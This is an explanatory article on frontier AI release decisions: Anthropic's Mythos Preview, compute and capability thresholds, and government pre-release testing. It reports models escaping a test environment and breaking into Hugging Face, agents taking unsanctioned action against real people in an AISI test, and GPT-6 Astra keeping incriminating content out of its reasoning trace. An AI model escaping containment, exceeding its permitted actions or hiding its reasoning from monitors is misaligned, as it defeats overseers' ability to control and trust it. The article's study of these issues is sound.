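# How governments decide whether a frontier AI system is fit to release

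## What a release decision is and who makes it

A release decision is the judgement that an AI model may be made available to people outside the company that built it. The decision matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, because nobody has yet seen what such a model does when many people use it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the developer normally decides. Governments there test models, ask developers for information or a delay, sometimes restrict access, and punish breaches afterwards, but a company does not ordinarily need a permit to launch. China requires an assessment before a public launch.

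The Western arrangement came under strain in April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to offer to everyone. The case also illustrates most of the vocabulary.

### The terms

Mythos Preview is a frontier model in the ordinary sense, a highly capable system that can do many kinds of work. A chess program is not a frontier model, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview, describes a single system that writes software, operates computers, does office work and assists with research, and rates it well above any model the company had trained before.

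Release, or deployment, means making a model available outside the company, to some users or to all. People use the word loosely, including Anthropic. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its public announcement, calls Mythos Preview "unreleased", but in the technical report of the same day the company writes that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners. The second usage is more exact, because fifty outside organisations are using the model.

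Internal deployment is use inside the company, before or without release. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The company first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) because it worried that the model might damage its own infrastructure. It had never before done such a review ahead of wide internal use. An opinion article in the Observer compares AI companies to drug laboratories, where dangerous compounds stay behind a barrier until testing ends. The comparison fits release better than internal deployment, because an untested compound does nothing in a freezer, whereas Anthropic's employees were already using the model.

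Developers can give outside users access to a model in two ways. Usually the developer keeps the model on servers and customers send requests over the internet. Partners use Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's own interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic can cut off any partner's access. The second way is to release an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains that customers can run such a model on their own infrastructure and modify it for special tasks. A developer that regrets releasing an open-weight model can't recall the downloaded copies, whereas it could close access to a model kept on its own servers.

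A dangerous capability is an ability that could do serious harm if someone misused it or if the model used it without being asked. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers. The model chained the flaws together so that an attacker with an ordinary user's access could take complete control of the machine. The people who maintain Linux want to find those flaws too, so the ability is hard to forbid outright.

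Safeguards are the measures that keep people from using a dangerous capability. A model may refuse a request for a working cyberattack. A classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs, may block the answer. The developer may also limit who gets access. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of the model, with no safeguards. It ran some of its risk tests on that version because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do the task.

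### The April 2026 decision on Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. These were largely the company's own claims. It published technical details only for some flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders confirm later that it already had the details. Even so, the claims made an old policy question urgent, because a private company was choosing for itself who should have a tool that could threaten banks, hospitals and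 power grids. Anthropic itself expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to caution, and the next company in that position might choose differently.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven named outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. The company would not widen access until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them first on a less risky model. By 6 October 2026 it had moved to three access tiers, in which qualifying security professionals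 could apply to use its most capable models, including the later Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocking classifiers.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, the most prominent release decision of the year, was discretionary. The company states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will assess catastrophic risks. The assessment under that policy covered four kinds of risk: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Hacking, the reason Anthropic held the model back, was not one of the four.

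Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted launch a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. Gizmodo recalled a partial precedent from 2019, when OpenAI judged its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI at the time. The Gizmodo article also quoted the complaint that developers talk up a model's dangers to advertise its power. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was still launching a product with listed prices, but OpenBSD and Linux had flaws that their maintainers needed to patch whatever Anthropic's motives were.

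### Four questions inside one decision

The question "Is it safe to release?" combines four separate questions, and people who argue about AI regulation often answer one while believing they have answered another.

Someone has to decide which models get reviewed, preferably by a rule that a company can apply before the review starts. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it measures the size of the effort and doesn't directly measure what the model can do. Anthropic concedes in the framework that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capability might then make more sense.

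Testers assess what a system can do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to examine its abilities in hacking, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in manipulating people, as well as the chance of losing control of it. The answers can be uncertain. Anthropic concluded that the model could not speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but held that view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

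Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on who will have the model and on what terms. Anthropic judged the same system fit for some fifty organisations under contract but unfit for the general public. Test results alone therefore do not determine whether a model should be released. A very capable model behind strict access controls may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download and alter.

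The last question is who has the legal power to block a release. A government could know everything about a model and still lack that power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a proposed American framework that would require developers to submit models before release to CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* later uses a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The Institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. That seems right, though even a well-staffed CAISI could only report its findings.

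### What a state can do

State involvement runs from almost nothing to outright control. From weakest to strongest, the main forms are these:

1. Published company policy. The developer writes down how it will judge its own models, and the state at most obliges it to publish. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one such document, and Anthropic lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that require similar openness.
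2. Notification. The developer tells an authority that a model is coming or that something has gone wrong. OpenAI informed the European Union's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.
3. Voluntary testing. A government body examines a model because the developer lets it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after public release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day review.
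4. Mandatory audit. The law obliges the developer to let an outsider check its models or its controls, without giving the outsider a veto. The federal American example is still a bill, the FRONTIER Act: a revision in progress in November 2026 would require audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
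5. Preclearance. The developer must obtain approval before release. China comes closest, with the security assessments and filings that it requires of certain generative AI services.
6. Withdrawal after release. The state makes a company take back a model that people are already using, as the US administration did in June 2026 when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

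The ranking is rough. Withdrawal comes last because it overrides a decision that a company has already made and customers may already depend on, but it is of little use against an open-weight model, where only the measures ranked before it can act in time. An audit may be a promise or a duty, depending on who imposes it. Six technology companies promised to bring in external auditors in the accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a commentary by lawyers, stresses that the document carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is friendlier and praises the accord's flexibility, but complains that companies must guess when the government may intervene and with what tools. The question of who may block a release is therefore still open after a summit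 of the people best placed to answer it.

At the end of 2026, the United States government had no general power to block a release. Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would create one and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also asks for legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, "beyond what exists in current law", with fines tied to global revenue. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A large developer may have commercial reasons to welcome rules that also bind cheaper rivals.

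Meanwhile, developers continued to make these decisions themselves. In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The company would decide for itself when to end the delay, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

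## Which models come under review: compute, revenue and capability thresholds

A government that wants to review frontier models must first decide which models to include. Most rules so far have used training compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns. California and New York also consider the developer's revenue. Since June 2026, the United States government has instead used a secret test of how well a model can hack. The choice matters because the same model can fall under one of these rules but not the others.

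### Counting operations

The unit is one operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer that knows the size of its model and of its training data can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model's prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the formula should include only those active parameters.

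Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

These numbers are realistic. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter open-weight model released in 2024.

An estimate from the hardware should come out about the same:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

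Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% utilisation for 52 days, they perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders often prefer to estimate compute this way because they may know roughly how many chips a company has but not the size of its model.

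The example model's training compute is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations but well below 10^26, the threshold that California uses and that the United States used in Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and to use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful attempts. If this takes another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, and whether the model has crossed the higher threshold depends on which operations count under the law.

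California's law, SB 53, expressly counts the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so the model now exceeds the state's threshold. Executive Order 14110 covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but did not mention later training. A developer could have argued that only the main run counted, and the Commerce Department could have replied that fine-tuning is training too. The model was already above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A recital to the EU's AI Act does count fine-tuning before release, which would matter for a smaller model with 6 × 10^24 operations in its main run and 5 × 10^24 afterwards.

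Sometimes a different company does the extra training, for instance on an open-weight model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, that company counts as the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A third of 3.6 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25, so a company that added 7 × 10^25 would take on the legal duties itself.

### Where each rule draws its line

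| Instrument | What it covers | What coverage triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | Models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 with mainly biological sequence data; computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the US government |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Under the Commission's guidelines, models above 10^23 operations that can generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
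| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models above 10^25 operations, and others that the Commission designates | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then risk assessment and incident reporting |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Public reports on new models and incident reports; from large developers, a published safety framework |
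| New York RAISE Act (as amended, from January 2027) | The same compute and revenue figures as California | Similar duties |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | A voluntary government review of up to 30 days |

China's filing rules contain no compute figure. They apply to public services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute as a temporary substitute for a definition that nobody yet knew how to apply. The order's text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what it can do. The model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy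 to modify to perform that well. It meets the definition even if it has safeguards. A company can't tell before training whether its model will meet this definition, so President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions and applied the compute threshold until they were ready.

Companies whose models crossed the threshold had to report their planned training runs, the measures protecting the model's parameters from theft, and the results of adversarial safety tests. The requirement also applied to companies that only intended to build such a model.

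The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. This makes sense only if the same amount of compute can indicate different levels of risk in different kinds of model, so that a fairly small model of genetic sequences may be more worrying than a much larger chatbot. The order also covered computing clusters. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, needs about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations, so the government would often have known about the hardware before the model existed.

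President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But a 2026 federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

The EU sets a compute threshold but allows exceptions in both directions. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", but its developer may present evidence that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, the quality of its data, its benchmark results and its number of users. Another criterion is the model's effect on the European market, which the law presumes to be large once the model has at least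 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can therefore bring in a small, cheap model that turns out to be dangerous, but only after someone notices the danger. It can also change the 10^25 threshold.

The American states added a revenue threshold to spare universities and small firms. SB 53 covers any developer of a model above 10^26 operations, but it imposes the heavier duties only on companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could therefore train an enormous model under the lighter duties. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would close that gap with an alternative test of $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

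*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large AI developers, whichever models they build or their customers use. A company's coverage would then not change from one training run to the next, and the dispute about fine-tuning would largely disappear. The obvious drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model might not be covered.

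As it puts SB 53 into effect, California also still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

### How well compute tracks danger

Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. De Mooy points out that a developer can measure it, can know it before training starts, and can't reach a high figure without expensive hardware. The hardware requirement keeps most people outside the law without any further exemption. With the chips in the earlier example, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A regulator who doubts a developer's figure can ask for the logs and check the arithmetic. This is easier than settling whether a model is "dangerous", which could take longer than the model stays in use.

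Training methods improve, so a fixed compute threshold catches less over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that pace held, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and the new model would fall below California's threshold.

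Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between compute and ability, because a modest amount of it can make a model much more capable. SB 53 counts the operations used for it, but this makes a difference only if they push the total over the threshold. None of these counts includes run-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. A developer may get better results by letting a model think ten times longer, without adding to its training compute.

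Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 is the more capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. A rule that ranked the two models by compute would put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, so its estimate doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

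De Mooy warns that developers can structure their compute to stay under a threshold, and she concludes that compute is a screen and should not define risk. She would pair it with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and attention to how widely and in what form a developer releases the model.

How accurate a screen has to be depends on what it triggers. If developers only have to file a report when a model crosses the threshold, covering some harmless models does little damage, and a low threshold is the sensible response to uncertainty. Compute alone is much too crude when crossing the threshold could delay a launch by months, because mistakes then have serious consequences. None of the compute thresholds in the table leads by itself to a ban on release. Compute works tolerably well for these more limited purposes, as long as someone keeps revising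 the thresholds and can add the models they miss.

### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, drops compute and tests for capability directly. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. Section 3(a) gives the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, 60 days to determine that threshold and build a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests with secret contents.

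The order is unclear about what the Director of the NSA decides. After the sentence about determining the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the Director, in consultation with other officials. Read literally, this means the Director sets the threshold. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, takes it to mean that the Director designates individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official both sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert placed to catch a mistake.

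On any of these readings, the NSA's Director has the decisive role. The agency also has its own interest in the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, which describes this as part of an effort to acquire leading AI systems faster. An agency that wants to use the best hacking models may be very good at recognising them, but it also has a reason to count more models as covered, because the order invites developers to hand those over early.

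Section 3(b) of the order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. The government is to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Neither provision lets developers determine for themselves whether a model meets the designation.

The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day, officials discussed the unpublished rules with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI and told them that open-weight models would not be tested, according to two sources cited in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models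 will not be put through*. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The order does not contain this exemption, and its definition depends only on cyber ability. The exemption is also odd on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw these models after release.

*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays American press reports that the framework covers closed, proprietary American models whose benchmark results show the "most advanced" cyber abilities. The White House and the developers may disagree about what "most advanced" means. The reports' sources expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify, and said that open-weight models might come under review later if their abilities jumped.

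If these accounts are right, there is little doubt that the framework covers a big closed developer's best model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its new Astra model and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is less clear whether the framework covers cheaper models from the same companies, updates to models already on sale, or models from firms that were not at the August meeting. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

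The phrase "most advanced" is relative, which is a problem because the frontier moves. A model that can break into a hospital network can still do so after a better model appears, but it may no longer be among the most advanced. Cooley notes that the agencies must "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, presumably so that it keeps up with the frontier. Whether they keep the benchmark at a fixed level of danger or raise it with every generation is secret, although it is one of the more important facts about the scheme.

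Even a published capability test would give a developer less notice than a compute threshold does. A company can estimate training compute from the planned number of parameters and training tokens before it buys any chips, but it can't test a model's hacking skill until the model exists. Keeping the test secret adds to the uncertainty, because the developer then can't run it on the finished model.

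### What a hacking test leaves out

Executive Order 14110 listed three examples of dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. The 2026 order keeps only cyberattacks. Under its text, a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent would not become a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

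The strongest general models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber test will probably catch most of them. It is more likely to miss specialised systems, such as the biological models for which the 2023 order set a much lower threshold.

The government has ways to measure the other dangers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISI, now called CAISSI, worked on with the company Scale AI. It has 600 questions about realistic chemistry whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models often recognised that a question could have harmful uses and answered it anyway. These results don't prove that a novice could make a weapon with the models' help, since answering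 exam questions is very different from laboratory work. They are still relevant evidence, but under Executive Order 14409 they don't affect which models come under review.

Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The scale would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Developers could look up the levels, each of which would have its own required safeguards.

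### The argument over secrecy

There is a serious case for keeping the benchmark classified. If the tests were public, a hostile government could work out which exploits American agencies can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) reports this argument in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* before criticising the scheme. Leaked questions would also make the results less reliable. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without the underlying skill. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also use public tests to train a model to fail.

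The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has separately argued against fixed rules in general. He told a conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it got through its own process, The Straits Times reports. Fixed thresholds do go out of date, but a published threshold can include a procedure for revising it. The European Commission, for example, has the power to change its threshold.

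Hickok replies that secrecy prevents smaller companies, academics and journalists from knowing what the threshold is, how the government set it, or whether it is applied consistently. Even a developer's own staff may not learn it if they lack security clearance. De Mooy's answer is more useful because she separates the threshold from the test. For decades, the US government has published the figures that bring a product under export controls, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore tell whether a product met the threshold. For AI, she proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests.

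The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability, unlike the length of an encryption key, has no unit that anyone can count. A published phrase like "can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help" would leave much open to dispute, and a published passing score would mean little to a company that couldn't see the test. But the security argument is about the test questions and what they reveal about American defences. It gives no reason to hide which broad abilities count, what kind of evidence the Director needs, or that open-weight models are exempt. The public learned of that exemption from people who had heard about a private meeting.

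## How government institutes test a model before release

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs models under review to find out what they can do. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In the United States, CAISI does this work within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither body can block a launch or force a developer to hand over a model.

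### From the agreement to the report

An evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer. UK AISI's agreements give it access to models before deployment, according to The Indian Express. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so its testers depend on the goodwill of American companies. Lately they have also needed the goodwill of the White House, which reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US had reviewed them. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

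According to MeriTalk, CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The count is CAISI's own, and the announcement doesn't specify how many of the evaluations took place before a launch.

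The testers then need the right kind of access, most importantly to versions of the model with and without safeguards. NIST writes that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI likewise tested OpenAI's September 2026 release, GPT-6 Astra, without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. This kind of testing shows what a model could do for someone who had broken through its safeguards or stolen it. Testers also need the version with safeguards to learn how hard they are to break through.

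UK AISI has examined pre-release snapshots of models, including one of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. If the developer keeps training the model after the snapshot, the results describe a slightly different version from the one customers get.

Some testers can also read a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes for itself while it works on a problem. UK AISI evidently saw Astra's trace, because its findings describe the contents. A trace can show whether a model knew it was breaking a rule, but traces are becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information.

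UK AISI has sometimes given models live internet access so that they could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these conditions as deliberately permissive. In one such test, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute ran its hardest cyber test later in the year without internet access.

GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on a simulated company network called Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve runs of that length, one after another, would take three weeks of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for a review. Testers can run attempts in parallel, but each attempt needs its own copy of the network, and someone still has to read what the model did.

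After the tests, the developer can use the findings to fix problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some. Its agreements provide for sharing information with developers, and evaluators from other parts of government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes. Companies don't have to include any of this in their published reports.

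The public learns the results of these tests later, if at all. UK AISI tested Astra's conduct before OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, but published its result on 28 September, 25 days too late for anyone to cite it against the launch. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did appear on UK AISI's blog in July. Published government assessments of American models now come mainly from Britain.

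### CAISI's changing place in government

CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and kept much the same main duties, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI.

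The more important change is who directs the centre's staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026), two anonymous former officials describe a recent request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remains in the Commerce Department.

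Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether they are right as long as the centre publishes nothing. Others hoped the move would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its allocation is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget by the AP's count, though in July Transformer put the gap at almost six to one in funding and more than three to one in staff. The centre also lacks a permanent leader. The White House removed one director in April, four days into the job, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

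### Cyber: an attack on a simulated company

UK AISI tests hacking partly with short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. The institute's suite has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

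Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attacker has to complete dozens of steps across many machines and keep track of them all. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which it can observe a whole attack. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them.

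For each attempt, the testers give the model access to the network and instruct it to attack that network. The model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next, until it finishes or uses 100 million tokens. The testers record how many of the 32 steps it completed.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average shows the difference between a model that nearly succeeds and one that gets stuck at the start, which a count of finished attacks would not show.

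The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. That conclusion is fair, and it is worrying because many small organisations have weak defences.

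The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an attack on computers that run physical equipment, and no model had solved it before.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model with a different rate could easily produce the same result. The 95% confidence interval, the usual measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only about one time in forty, and three or fewer would be just as rare if it were 65%. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

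The interval for the newer version's six successes is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, chance would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. The improvement on this range could therefore be luck, and the newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it is stronger. Counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also vary. Digital Watch reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, and a later post from AISI gives 3 of 10.

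A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a model fails all of 30 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

A model that succeeds nearly one time in ten could fail 30 attempts in a row. An attacker who can try a hundred times would still be likely to succeed with it. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. A median run of OpenAI's newer model GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a government can afford. They would also take more than 4,600 hours of running time.

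These intervals account only for chance variation within one test. They assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, and a regulator can't use them to judge whether the simulated network resembles a real hospital's.

### Biology: a trial with novices

Biological danger is harder to simulate because much of the difficulty of making a weapon is in the laboratory work. UK AISI has described the common shortcut of asking a model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. This kind of test has the same weakness as the DualChem benchmark.

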